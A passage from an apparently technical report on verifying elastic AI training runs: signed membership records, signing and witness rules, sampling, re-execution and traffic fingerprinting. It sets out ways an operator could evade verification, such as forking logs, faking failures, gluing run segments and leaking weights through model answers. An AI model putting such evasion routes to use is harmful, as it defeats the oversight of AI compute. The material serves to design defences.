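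The closing half can record roles with one bit per replica per step, 1 for training and 0 for catching up. The bits don't need replica names because the order of the replicas is fixed for the whole view. Chockler and colleagues describe applications that save space in the same way, by sending a list of values in the order of the view's members.

A standby server that starts working does open a new view. It leaves the standby group and enters a replica, so both lists change.

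### One failure, written out

An example run has four replicas, A, B, C and D. Each has 1,024 servers with eight GPUs per server, the same size as a replica in Meta's full-scale test. Another 20 servers are on standby. The run begins at 12:00, and each step takes 20 seconds.

1. In step 99, all four replicas compute their gradients and start to exchange them. Server 17 in replica A fails before the exchange is over. Every GPU in B has already received its complete sum, but some GPUs in C and D have not.
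2. After the time limit, B applies the sum to its model and moves on. C and D discard their gradients and prepare to repeat the step.
3. The survivors compare step numbers. B is about to start step 100, while C and D are still at step 99. B therefore counts as healthy, and the other two copy its state from the end of step 99.
4. B trains step 100 alone. C and D contribute zeros and end the step with the same model as B.
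5. B, C and D all train from step 101 onwards.
6. Meanwhile, a standby replaces server 17. All of A's servers reboot and attest again.
7. A returns at step 140. It copies the state from the end of step 139, contributes zeros in step 140 and trains again from step 141.

This produces three records:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | r | r | r |
| View number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
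| Previous hash | None | Hash of record 1 | Hash of record 2 |
| Roster (the record holds only the root and the count) | A.1, B.1, C.1, D.1; 20 standbys | B.1, C.1, D.1; 20 standbys | A.2, B.1, C.1, D.1; 19 standbys |
| Changes and reasons | Start of run | A.1 left; server 17 silent, suspected crash | A.2 joined; standby 3 replaced server 17; cause now known to be GPU memory |
| First step | 1 | 100 | 140 |
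| Parallel layout | Standard layout, four replicas | Standard layout, three replicas | Standard layout, four replicas |
| State digest | Initial state | State after step 99, from B | State after step 139, same digest from B, C and D |
| Evidence root | Covers 4,116 servers | Old evidence for B, C, D and the standbys | New evidence for A, old evidence for the rest |
| Software measurements | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
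| Opening time | 12:00 | 12:36 | 12:49 |
| Last committed step in the previous view | None | A 98, B 99, C 98, D 98 | B 139, C 139, D 139 |
| Roles in the previous view | None | A, B, C and D trained in steps 1–99 | B trained in steps 100–139; C and D caught up in step 100 and trained in steps 101–139 |

The opening time of record 2 allows for a stall of about three minutes, as in Meta's test. A's only catch-up step, step 140, falls in view 3, so it will appear in record 4.

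Step 99 shows why the record needs both the committed steps and the roles. Replica A never applied step 99 to its own model, so its last committed step is 98. But B's complete sum included the gradients from A, C and D, so all four replicas contributed to step 99, even though three of them didn't commit it. The step belongs to view 1 because a message counts in the view in which its sender sent it.

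Copying B's model also affects which data C and D use next. They discarded their gradients for step 99 and were about to train on the same data again. B's model already includes that work, so after copying it they must go on to their next batches. The same applies to A when it returns. Otherwise, the run would break Meta's requirement to use each batch exactly once. The data positions behind the state digest of record 2 would show whether C and D moved on.

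In step 100, three replicas belong to the view but only B trains, so Meta's learning-rate rule would give a factor of √(1/4) = 0.5. Anyone reproducing the run from the roster alone would count three replicas out of four and use √(3/4), or about 0.87.

The difference is much smaller for the amount of computing. View 2 has three replicas and 40 steps, or 120 replica-steps, and the roles show that 118 of them involved training.

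Replica A's 8,192 GPUs are outside the run from 12:36 to 12:49, or about 1,800 GPU-hours. From the records, a verifier can work out how much GPU time the operator must account for and on which machines, but not what the machines were doing. The fresh evidence in record 3 establishes that A's servers had approved software when they came back, but they could have run something else during those 13 minutes.

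To hide this gap, the operator might delete record 2 and claim that A had trained throughout. The view numbers would then jump from 1 to 3, and the previous hash in record 3 would not match the hash of record 1. To cover this up, the operator would have to rewrite record 3 and every later record, and get them all signed again.

The same fields can describe a return to a checkpoint. Suppose a power failure stops all four replicas during step 250, and the run resumes from the checkpoint saved after step 200. The next record would give 249 as the last committed step of each replica and 201 as the first step of the new view. A verifier can tell from these numbers that the run performed steps 201 to 249 twice and that only the second pass led to the final model. The new record's state digest should match the checkpoint's.

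A log of views can also help the operator after a total failure. Birman notes that the group then needs to find the processes that failed last, because they have the most recent state. He writes that this is difficult in general but easy if the system has logged every view.

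## Who should sign a view change, and how are rival histories prevented?

When a machine leaves the cluster, others have to sign the record of its departure, because a crashed server can't. An evicted server may have hung, and even if it still responds, nobody has to ask it to sign. A cloud machine with two minutes' notice could sign a statement of its last step, but a rule that required this statement would fail at the first crash. Encrypted group chats already have another member sign the commit that removes somebody.

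The signatures also have to establish which record comes next, because a hash chain doesn't stop an operator from signing two different records with the same view number and previous hash. Doing so creates a fork, which is a pair of histories that share a beginning and then contradict each other, although each passes every check on its own.

### Four signing rules

No published training system appears to sign its membership changes, so the four rules below are possible designs. In all four, each replica's leader signs on its behalf, and attestation evidence ties the leader's key to approved hardware and software.

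- **Coordinator only:** the service that decides the membership signs the record.
- **All members:** every replica in the new view signs.
- **Survivors and newcomers:** a majority of the old view's replicas sign the record as the successor to the previous one, and every replica that joins signs its acceptance.
- **Witnessed:** the operator follows one of the other rules and also obtains a countersignature from an independent log or from the verifier.

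The all-members rule and the survivors-and-newcomers rule often collect signatures from the same machines, but only the second ties every view to the one before it. A view made up entirely of new machines would satisfy the all-members rule.

| Rule | What the signatures prove | If the coordinator's record is false | If the coordinator crashes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator only | The holder of the coordinator's key issued the record | No other machine has to agree to it | No records until a replacement has a valid key | Milliseconds |
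| All members | Every listed replica accepted the same record | Any honest replica can refuse | The replicas need a new coordinator to draft the record | Probably under a second, but one silent replica can block it |
| Survivors and newcomers | Most of the old view accepted this successor, and the newcomers agreed to join | Honest survivors can deny it a majority | The survivors can approve a new coordinator | Probably under a second, without waiting for slow survivors |
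| Witnessed | An outsider saw the record at a certain time and had signed no rival to it | The witness can't detect false contents, but it can refuse a second version | Depends on the rule underneath | A second or two, while training continues |

The choice between them is unlikely to depend on signing time. Meta's query for healthy replicas already takes 700 milliseconds at the start of each 20-second step, and the leaders could send their signatures with it. In PyTorch's torchft, each replica's manager could sign after collecting the reports at the end of a step.

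Collecting a signature from every server would take longer. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, tested a protocol called CoSi, which merges signatures along a tree. With 8,192 signers and an artificial round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds, producing a combined signature took slightly over 2 seconds. Collecting the signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 signers. CoSi also lists the missing signers, so a crashed server doesn't invalidate the combined signature.

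A cluster of 12,288 servers might need 3 seconds per view change. With 160 view changes a day, that adds up to eight minutes, or 0.6% of the time, which is lost only if training has to wait. After a crash, the job stalls for about three minutes anyway.

### Two lighthouses, two quorums

Forks can happen by accident. According to PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* for torchft, a membership change is safe only if at least one replica belongs to both the old and the new membership. That replica carries the model forward. The join_timeout_ms setting makes the Lighthouse, torchft's membership server, wait for earlier replicas, which makes an overlap more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

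PyTorch also warns that replicas connected to different Lighthouses can form two distinct quorums, called a split brain. Suppose a run has four replicas, A, B, C and D, and the operator starts a second Lighthouse because the first one seems to have crashed. A and B connect to one, and C and D to the other. Both pairs belonged to the old view, so both new views satisfy the overlap condition. Each pair then trains step 100 on its own data, and the run now has two models and two valid candidates for record 2. The overlap condition ensures that the model carries over to a new view, but it doesn't prevent two rival views from each continuing the same model.

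PyTorch's remedy is to connect every replica to the same Lighthouse, or to set the minimum quorum size to at least a majority of the replicas. With four replicas, the minimum would be three, so neither pair could continue. But with such a minimum, the run stops whenever too few replicas are healthy. In PyTorch's test with random failures, as few as one of the 30 servers took part in a step, so the minimum was evidently far below the 16 needed for a majority.

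A single Lighthouse is also a single point of failure, so PyTorch recommends a dedicated machine and automatic restarts. A spare Lighthouse would keep the run going after a crash, but it would make a split brain possible. A consensus service can lose a machine and keep running without a split brain.

### Why overlapping majorities allow only one successor

Meta's consensus service resembles two such systems, Chubby and Delos. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a well-documented algorithm of this kind. Raft keeps the same log on several servers, typically five, and an elected leader adds the entries. A group of five can lose two servers and still continue.

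View records can rely on majorities, as Raft does. In a view with n members, a new record counts only if more than n/2 of them have signed it as the successor.

1. Record X has signatures from more than n/2 members.
2. A rival record, Y, also has signatures from more than n/2 members.
3. Together that makes more than n signatures, but there are only n members, so at least one member signed both.
4. If no member ever signs two successors to the same record, X and Y can't both count.

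With four replicas, a majority is three, and any two groups of three have at least two replicas in common.

This works as long as everyone counts against the same list of members, which is difficult while the list is changing. Ongaro and Ousterhout give the example of a group that grows from three servers to five. If servers 1 and 2 have not yet received the change, they can elect a leader as a majority of the old three, while servers 3, 4 and 5, which have received it, can elect a different leader as a majority of the new five.

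Raft avoids this with a transitional stage called joint consensus:

1. The leader adds an entry to the log that contains both the old list and the new one.
2. Once a server has stored this entry, it accepts a decision only with a majority of the old members and, separately, a majority of the new ones.
3. When both majorities have stored the joint entry, the leader adds another entry with only the new list.
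4. When a majority of the new members have stored that one, the removed servers can shut down.

At no time can the old group and the new group each make a decision without the other.

A simpler method is to add or remove one server at a time. A majority of n servers has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members, and a majority of n + 1 servers has at least ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These minimum sizes add up to n + 2, but there are only n + 1 servers in all, so the two majorities must share at least one server. The method seems to suit elastic training, in which replicas usually fail one at a time.

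The method had a bug, though, which *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) explains. Any majority of a new list shares a replica with any majority of its parent, but majorities of two rival lists with the same parent may share none. Suppose one leader removes A from the four replicas, leaving B, C and D, while a rival leader removes D, leaving A, B and C. C and D are a majority of the first list, and A and B are a majority of the second, so both changes can succeed. In the repaired version of Raft, a new leader must commit an entry of its own before changing the membership. The survivors-and-newcomers rule also avoids the problem, because both rivals would need three signatures from the same four replicas.

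Changing one member at a time can also leave the group in a weak intermediate state. Cockroach Labs, which makes a distributed database, used to get through this state quickly, but later switched to joint consensus. A training run can't get through it quickly because rebuilding a failed replica takes about ten minutes.

A majority also can't form if too many members disappear at once. If Meta's 12 test replicas were spread evenly over their four buildings, a power failure in two buildings would leave 6 of 12, which is not a majority. The survivors would still have a usable model but couldn't approve the next view. The MySQL database lets an administrator force a new membership in this situation, for instance when only two of five servers remain. Its documentation calls this a last resort and warns that it can create a split brain if the excluded servers are still running. A training operator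 would want a similar override, and the record should mark any forced view so that a verifier knows it lacks a majority.

### An operator can vote twice

The last step in the proof of a single successor assumes that no member signs twice. Ongaro and Ousterhout can assume this because they consider only servers that fail by stopping. But an operator that controls every machine can install software that signs any number of successors.

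Other agreement protocols can withstand f malicious members only if they have at least 3f + 1 members in total. Syta and colleagues calculate that with more than 3,000 signers, up to 1,000 could conspire without being able to rewrite the log. In a training cluster, though, all the signers belong to one operator, so even thousands of extra signatures from its servers don't add an independent party.

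Protected hardware could help by signing only one successor to each view, as long as the operator can't reset it to an earlier state. Without such hardware, member signatures mainly protect against accidents and against someone who has stolen only the coordinator's key.

An operator might have a reason to fork its records. Suppose replica A, with 8,192 GPUs, fails and returns at step 140. The operator writes one version of record 3 with this step and another in which A returns at step 240. The versions differ by 100 steps of 20 seconds, or about 4,600 GPU-hours. The operator would show the first version, in which the GPUs were busy during those steps, to an inspector checking for unexplained chip time, and the second, in which they were absent, to an auditor enforcing a limit on training compute. Both versions would have all the required signatures.

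### Witnesses outside the operator's control

The two inspectors would discover the fork if they compared records. Websites face a similar problem with the certificates that prove their identity. Certificate Transparency, specified by the internet standards body IETF in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), puts these certificates into public append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes to old ones. Anyone can audit the certificates and the logs. But a dishonest log can show different versions to different people, and *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that nobody can detect this without knowing what others have seen.

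Certificate Transparency normally relies on auditors who exchange information afterwards. A witness is an independent party that can intervene earlier, by countersigning a log only if the new version extends the one it signed before. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* would apply to view records as follows.

1. The operator adds a record to its log and signs a short summary, which consists mainly of the log's length and its Merkle root. (The protocol calls this summary a "checkpoint", but it has nothing to do with the checkpoints that store a model.)
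2. The operator sends the summary to the witness, along with the log's previous length and a few hashes proving that the new log begins with all the old records.
3. The witness checks the operator's signature and looks up the last summary it countersigned for this run.
4. If the previous length doesn't match, or if the proof fails, the witness refuses.
5. Otherwise, the witness saves the new summary and then returns a signature with the time.

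If the witness has countersigned the log with A's return at step 140, it has a stored length of 3. When the operator submits the other version as an extension of record 2, the length doesn't match the stored one. If the operator instead claims to be extending the three-record log, the proof fails because the rival log has a different record 3. The witness must save before it signs, because if it signed first and crashed before saving, it could later sign the rival version.

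The operator has now signed two logs that can't both be true, and anyone can check those signatures. A dishonest witness can't fabricate this evidence because it doesn't have the operator's key. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes the same protection for two logs that record each other's Merkle roots. The protection fails if the operators of both logs collude. Competing AI companies or rival states might be suitable witnesses for each other, since they have little reason to collude.

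The argument about overlapping majorities becomes useful again with several witnesses, because the operator doesn't control these voters. Suppose there are four witnesses and a valid record needs three signatures. Two rival records would have at least two witnesses in common, and even if one of them colluded with the operator, the other would refuse to sign both. If two signatures were enough, the operator could take each version to a different pair. All verifiers therefore have to insist on the same witness list and threshold. The witnesses don't need to communicate with each other.

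A newer proposal comes closer to what a private training cluster needs. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, lets the operator keep its log and publish only the summaries. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and it builds on the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025), which generalises the approach of Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statements. Several of Mih's requirements would carry over to view records:

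- **A declared interval:** an operator that publishes summaries must announce the longest time between them, so that a missing summary is noticeable.
- **Independent witnesses:** the operator has to name them. A witness that the operator runs itself counts only as another copy of the log.
- **No claims in advance:** anything after the last witnessed summary is only as trustworthy as an unwitnessed log.

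At 160 view changes a day, the operator could request a countersignature for each one, about every nine minutes. If it instead sent one summary an hour, it could rewrite the last six or seven records before a witness saw them. Training can continue while a countersignature is pending, so an unavailable witness delays only the claims. Witnesses would see no device identities, but the log's growth could show competitors how often the cluster fails. Sending summaries on a fixed schedule and padding the log with empty entries would hide this.

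A witness's signature could also serve as a nonce, since the operator can't predict it. If the witness then countersigns the record containing the resulting evidence, that evidence must have been produced between the two signatures.

However, witnesses can't tell whether a record is true, and Mih says that witnessing a log of false records doesn't make them true. Witnesses also can't prove that the operator has no other log.

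A coordinator can create a fork by accident if it crashes after sending record 3, restarts from an older backup, and issues a different record 3. Mih wants witnesses to treat such a fork as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. An honest operator should therefore save every record on several machines before sending it, as a consensus service does. The service's overlapping majorities protect an honest operator from its own crashes, but witnesses are still needed to protect everyone else from a dishonest operator.

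### Signing A's crash and return

According to record 2 of the run with replicas A to D, A left after a crash. According to record 3, it returned as A.2 with a replacement server.

| Rule | Who signs record 2 | Who signs record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator only | The coordinator | The coordinator |
| All members | B, C and D | A.2, B, C and D |
| Survivors and newcomers | At least three of the old four, so B, C and D | At least two of B, C and D, plus A.2 |
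| Witnessed | The signers under any rule above, plus three of four witnesses | The signers under any rule above, plus three of four witnesses |

With A gone, all three survivors have to sign record 2. A larger group can tolerate more missing signatures. If one of 12 replicas crashed, signatures from 7 of the 11 survivors would be enough.

C and D can confirm the new roster immediately, but not the state digest, because only B has applied step 99. The others copy the resulting state while B trains step 100, so C and D should sign about one step later, after they have copied and hashed it. If B crashed before they finished copying, the state after step 99 would be lost, and if C and D had already signed, they would have certified a model that no longer existed.

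Meta's system also differs from torchft in how many replicas are sure to hold the latest step. PyTorch's *Protocol* bases its consistency guarantee on the claim that a majority always holds it. In Meta's system, a single replica can be ahead of all the others, so signatures from a majority don't mean that a majority has the latest model.

A.2 is new in view 3, so its signature doesn't count towards the majority that admits it. Raft similarly lets new servers catch up as non-voting members first. From record 4 onwards, A.2 counts like any other replica. Signatures from A.1 no longer count, even if one of its old servers turns out to be working.

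The coordinator's signature and three witness signatures would be enough to establish a single history for a verifier who distrusts the operator. The survivors' signatures add protection against coordinator faults with little overhead, so collecting them too seems worthwhile.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

A power failure can stop all four replicas at once, and after a full restart none of them still holds the model in memory. The machines keep their identities, so a majority of the old view could sign the next record, but their signatures would prove only that the same devices had returned. The link to the earlier model is a file on a disk that the operator controls.

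Continuity then depends on the state digest. In the earlier example of a power failure, the run returns to the checkpoint from step 200. View 3 began at step 140, so record 3 contains the digest of the state after step 139, and no view record contains the one for step 200. The log therefore needs an additional type of entry for checkpoints:

1. After step 200, the replicas hash their state, and the coordinator enters the step number and digest in the log. The witnesses countersign the log.
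2. The power fails during step 250.
3. The machines reboot and produce fresh attestation evidence.
4. The replicas load the checkpoint and hash it again before training.
5. Record 4 opens a new view with 201 as its first step and includes this digest. Every replica signs as a newcomer, and the coordinator and witnesses sign as usual.
6. The verifier checks that the digest matches the one in the log for step 200.

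The log entry must exist before the failure. Otherwise, the operator could load a model that it had trained elsewhere and log its digest afterwards. If the witnesses had signed the entry before the failure, the operator would have to find a second model with the same hash, which is infeasible.

With a checkpoint every 100 steps, this adds at most 43 entries a day. Salpekar and colleagues report that only one replica in Meta's system writes the weights and optimizer state to storage. The other healthy replicas hold the same values, so they can hash their own copies and sign the digest too. Meta saves the positions in the training data at every step, so these need more care. The restarted run has to use the positions from step 200. If it used the latest ones, it would skip the data from steps 201 to 249, even though the restored model has not learned from that data.

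A power failure could also destroy the coordinator's signing key. Mih's draft requires the old key to sign the announcement of a new one, which is impossible if the old key is gone. The first record of a run should therefore name a backup key, which the operator keeps somewhere else.

A matching digest also can't show that only one run continued from the checkpoint. An operator could load the same file on two sets of machines and train two different models, perhaps to compare data mixtures, and both would start with the correct digest. The log allows only one to continue as the original run. The other should receive a new run identifier and refer to the checkpoint entry as its origin. If the operator never declares the second run, no witness will see it, and a verifier would have to look for it by accounting for the chips.

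## How does an outside verifier check the sequence, and what can it miss?

A verifier can check most of the sequence with a short program that compares numbers and hashes. Before the run, it needs the operator's public key, the list of witnesses, the manufacturers' certificates and the reference values for approved software. For each new view record, the program then makes seven checks:

1. **Signatures:** the coordinator, a majority of the old view's replicas, every newcomer and enough witnesses have signed the record.
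2. **Links:** the record contains the correct hash of the previous one. The run identifier is the same, and the view number is one higher.
3. **Steps:** the new view begins one step after the highest step that any replica committed in the old view. A lower number is acceptable only after a return to a checkpoint, and then the state digest must match the log's entry for that checkpoint.
4. **Roster:** the program applies the listed changes to the old roster, computes the Merkle root and gets the root in the new record.
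5. **Time:** the length of the old view fits the number of steps in it.
6. **Evidence:** every server that joined, rebooted or loaded new software has valid attestation evidence. The program also asks a random sample of the other servers for fresh reports.
7. **Other copies:** the log contains the latest summary that each witness countersigned.

In the run with replicas A to D, B had committed step 99 when view 1 ended, so view 2 had to begin at step 100. A later start would suggest a missing view, and an earlier one would count some steps twice. View 2 ran 40 steps from 12:36 to 12:49, or about 20 seconds per step. If it had ended at 13:09, each step would have taken about 50 seconds, and the verifier would ask what 24,576 GPUs had been doing for the extra 20 minutes.

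If any of the first four checks or the last one fails, the verifier has reason to reject the log from that point on. If the timing is unusual or a single server sends a bad report, the verifier should ask questions before rejecting anything, because hardware can be slow or broken without anyone cheating.

### What the proofs cost

The roster check requires a copy of the old roster, which the operator may want to keep private, but the verifier can use hashes of the entries instead. For a cluster of 12,500 servers (100,000 GPUs), a list of 32-byte hashes takes up 400 kilobytes, and an ordinary computer can recompute the root from it in a few milliseconds.

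To check one server, the verifier needs that server's entry and an inclusion proof, the hashes that connect the entry to the root. With 12,500 servers, which is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴, the proof has 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. For a rebuilt replica with about 780 servers, separate proofs would total 350 kilobytes. Sending all the hashes in that replica together takes only 25 kilobytes, plus a few more hashes to connect the replica to the root.

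Hashing the entries can hide duplicates. Each entry is hashed with a random number to prevent guessing, so an operator could list the same server twice with different random numbers, and the two hashes would look unrelated. Approved software on each server could prevent this by computing a tag from the server's secret key and the run identifier. A server would produce the same tag throughout a run, so the verifier could spot duplicates, but its tag would change between runs, so competitors couldn't use it to track the server from one run to another.

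### How many servers to sample

Suppose k of n servers would fail a fresh check, and the verifier picks m servers at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the k is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/n)^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation works as long as the sample is a small part of the cluster. For n = 12,500, the exact formula gives:

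| Faulty servers | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 8% | 24% |
| 12 | 25% | 63% | 96% |
| 125 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding a single bad server. Repeated sampling helps if that server stays. Over a whole day, a verifier that drew a new sample of 300 at each of 160 views would have a 98% chance of selecting it at least once. Duplicate entries without tags are harder to find, because the verifier has to draw both copies in the same sample. If 125 servers appeared twice, a sample of 300 would contain a matching pair only about 7% of the time.

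The operator must not know in advance which machines will be inspected, but it may object if the verifier alone chooses them. A coin-flip protocol solves this by generating random numbers that neither side controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses one. Each side commits to a secret number, for instance by publishing its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is.

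### What a valid sequence establishes

A log can pass all seven checks and still give a false picture of the cluster, because the operator supplies much of its content.

| Claim | What a valid sequence contributes | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has not altered old records | Proof, from the time when the witnesses signed | Witnesses that don't collude with the operator |
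| The listed newcomers had approved software when they joined | Proof, if the chips' keys are secure | Trust in the manufacturer |
| No other machines contributed | Nothing | Machine counts and network records |
| Machines outside the run were idle | The length of their absence | Power readings or further attestation |
| Each machine left for the stated reason | A dated statement by the operator | Failure rates and inspection of parts |
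| Every listed replica did its share | A signed list of roles | Re-execution and timing |

### Machines that never appear in the log

A larger sample doesn't help the verifier find an unlisted machine, because the sample is drawn from the roster. Protecting the gradient exchange with a group key that changes at every view would shut out machines that never attested or have since left. At 160 views a day, a stolen key would work for about nine minutes on average.

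A listed server could still pass on the work of unlisted machines, but for a large model this would require a lot of traffic. A gradient for 2 trillion weights takes 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. An unlisted replica would have to deliver one every 20 seconds, or 200 gigabytes per second. Baker and colleagues put the capacity of server-level connections at around 100 gigabytes per second, so the operator would need at least two servers as relays, which would also have to do their normal work. Compressing the gradients would reduce the traffic needed.

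Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy part of the data passing between servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a small random sample. They consider showing from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program an unsolved problem. Looking for unlisted machines seems easier, since the verifier mainly needs to know which cables carry traffic and how much, and could then compare these totals with the roster. The operator's own switches keep similar records.

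A low-tech alternative is to count the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The number of machines found should equal the number on the roster plus those on standby, under repair or in other declared jobs. An unlisted replica of 780 servers would be hard to overlook. But the paper warns that a large training run could be split among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places, so the verifier also has to consider machines in other buildings.

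### Fingerprinting the traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues address the connection to the outside world. They want to make it infeasible for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of a data centre unnoticed. Their design puts a gateway on every data link between the cluster and the outside:

1. The gateway overwrites fields in the packet headers that could carry hidden messages, using the random numbers from the coin-flip protocol. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
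2. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, let each side observe what the other side's equipment does. Neither has to trust the other's processors.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a facility that both sides have secured, where a computer repeats the work and compares the hashes.

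If the verifier checks 3,200 records at random, it has a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of all records, however many there are. In a deliberately wasteful scenario, 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot would generate 200 petabytes of hashes a year for the verifier and 1,260 petabytes of data for the operator. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

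Nobody has built the gateway yet, and its design focuses on traffic from finished models that answer customers. An operator could still leak information by hiding it in small variations of the model's answers, at up to 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. But a remote cluster that secretly took part in the training would need an updated model after every step, and sending one of 4 terabytes at this rate would take more than nine days. The gateway also hashes incoming data but doesn't limit hidden messages in it.

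The gateway treats the whole cluster as one unit, so a changing roster doesn't affect the hashing, but the gateway can't identify which machines are in a job. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that inspectors monitor the building, and frequent repairs make this harder. At Meta's estimated failure rate, up to 80 servers a day might leave the building for repair, and each could carry terabytes of data on its drives. The operator would have to keep the drives inside or let inspectors watch them being destroyed.

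### Machines that leave and work elsewhere

A verifier can use the records to check how long each machine was away, and so estimate the most undeclared work it could have done in that time. At Meta's estimated failure rate, the absences add up to about 82,000 GPU-hours a day. Training a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 6.2 million GPU-hours at the speed of Meta's test. An operator that diverted all of the absent time would need about 75 days to train such a model, or 48 if it also used all its standbys. The risk is therefore serious for a run of several months but minor for a run of three weeks.

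The verifier can narrow this down further with electricity meters. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting them to each server's power supply to count the hours its chips are active. A server that is switched off can't be training another model, but one that is switched on may be undergoing a legitimate stress test, which draws as much power as training does. A machine that can run a stress test can usually attest to its software too, so the view record could have a third list, next to the replicas and the standbys, for machines under repair. Each machine on it would either be off according to its meter or attest that it was running an approved diagnostic program.

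A count stored on each chip could provide another check. Baker and colleagues propose that chips securely record how many workload certificates they have generated, so that an operator can't discard one unnoticed. If a GPU left the run with a count of 41 and returned with 43, it would have taken part in two other certified workloads while it was away. The count wouldn't include work done without a certificate.

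False reasons for a departure are harder to detect. An operator might report a crash when it wanted the machines for something else. Cankaya and colleagues consider a similar trick, faking hardware failures to send a message to the outside, and recommend looking for suspicious failure rates. From Meta's figures for its Llama 3 model, they calculate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is 48 a day for 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues' estimate for the same size comes to 80 a day, while their count on a smaller cluster implies about 29.

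Because the normal failure rate is uncertain, a dishonest operator could report many false failures without standing out. If its true rate were 29 failures a day, it could report 51 more and still be within the published range. At ten minutes each, these would free about 52,000 GPU-hours a day, or 2% of the cluster. Observing the cluster for longer doesn't remove the uncertainty, which comes from real differences between clusters, not chance.

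Physical evidence may be more useful than statistics. A GPU with faulty memory should still have faulty memory a week later, so inspectors could test a random sample of the parts the operator removed. They could also compare the log with repair tickets and the manufacturer's records of returned parts, which are harder to forge because another company holds them. Some failures, such as kernel faults that a reboot fixes, leave nothing to inspect. An operator that reported far more of these than the 5.8% on Meta's 32,000-GPU job would warrant closer scrutiny.

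### Members that do no work

The opposite trick is to keep a replica on the roster while its GPUs work on something else. The verifier can look for this by repeating part of the training. It takes the model state from the start of a view, trains with the recorded data and software until the next state digest, and compares the results. If the real model wasn't trained on that replica's share of the data, the results won't match.

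An average view of 27 steps takes 100,000 GPUs nine minutes, or 15,000 GPU-hours. A verifier with 1,000 similar GPUs would need 15 hours to repeat it, so it could check one or two of each day's 160 views. It would also need the exact layout of the original machines, which the view record contains along with their roles. The layout matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions slightly affects the result. Where exact agreement isn't possible, Baker and colleagues suggest modeling the normal variation statistically, so that larger differences stand out.

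Re-execution shows whether the declared data and program produce the declared model, but not which machines did the work. The model would be correct in both of the following cases. If 11 of 12 replicas secretly do the twelfth's share of the work, each step takes about 9% longer. If an unlisted thirteenth replica helps process the declared data, each listed GPU appears to perform 487 trillion operations per second instead of 450. Both figures are plausible because the efficiency of AI chips varies widely with the workload and the software. Network records might reveal an idle replica that exchanges no gradients, unless the operator has it send zeros.

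A random sample is also unlikely to find a single false join. Baker and colleagues describe "gluing" attacks, in which an operator presents genuine pieces of different training runs as one continuous run, so that only the points where the pieces meet are false. An elastic run has about 160 points a day where this could happen, and a verifier that repeats 1% of the views has a 1% chance of choosing the one with the false join. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment. For example, a verifier could look for sudden jumps in the weights or check whether the model has memorised its most recent training data unusually well, as models from genuine runs tend to.

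An operator can also hide other work by falsely claiming to have repeated steps from a checkpoint. Suppose it trains steps 201 to 249 once, then claims that a power failure forced it to repeat them. If the training is exactly reproducible, the second pass should give the same digests as the first, so the operator can submit the old digests and use the machines for something else. With 32,768 GPUs and 20 seconds per step, this frees about 8,900 GPU-hours. One countermeasure is to make the repeated work depend on a number that didn't exist during the first pass, an idea Baker and colleagues mention for workloads in general. The operator could take the random seed for the second pass from the latest witness signature.

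### A record of every training step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the need for a large verification cluster by having the operator repeat some of its own steps. Their software produces a signed hash chain with an entry for every training step:

1. Before the step, the software records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. The operator carries out the step, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
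3. The software computes a random-looking number from these entries and a secret. This number selects about 1% of the steps for a replay.
4. If it selects the step, the software restores the old state, runs the declared training program again and compares the results.
5. The software signs the entry and replaces its signing key, so each key signs only one entry.

The operator has to commit to each step's result before learning whether the verifier will replay it. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single false step has a 99% chance of escaping replay. The chance that k false steps all escape is 0.99^k, or about 5% for 300 steps.

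The fingerprint of the weights must be quick to compute because it is taken at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns and hash the result. A change δ to one row of weights goes undetected only if δQ = 0. If Q has l columns, an operator would practically always have to change at least l + 1 weights in the row to avoid detection.

The mathematical guarantee is still weak for a change designed to fit this blind spot, because a replay then compares only one weight chosen at random. If the change affects one weight in a million, the guaranteed chance that a replay finds it is only one in a million. For such changes, Liu and Sharma rely on experiments in which they optimized a model specifically to evade the fingerprint. The fingerprint still exposed every change they tried.

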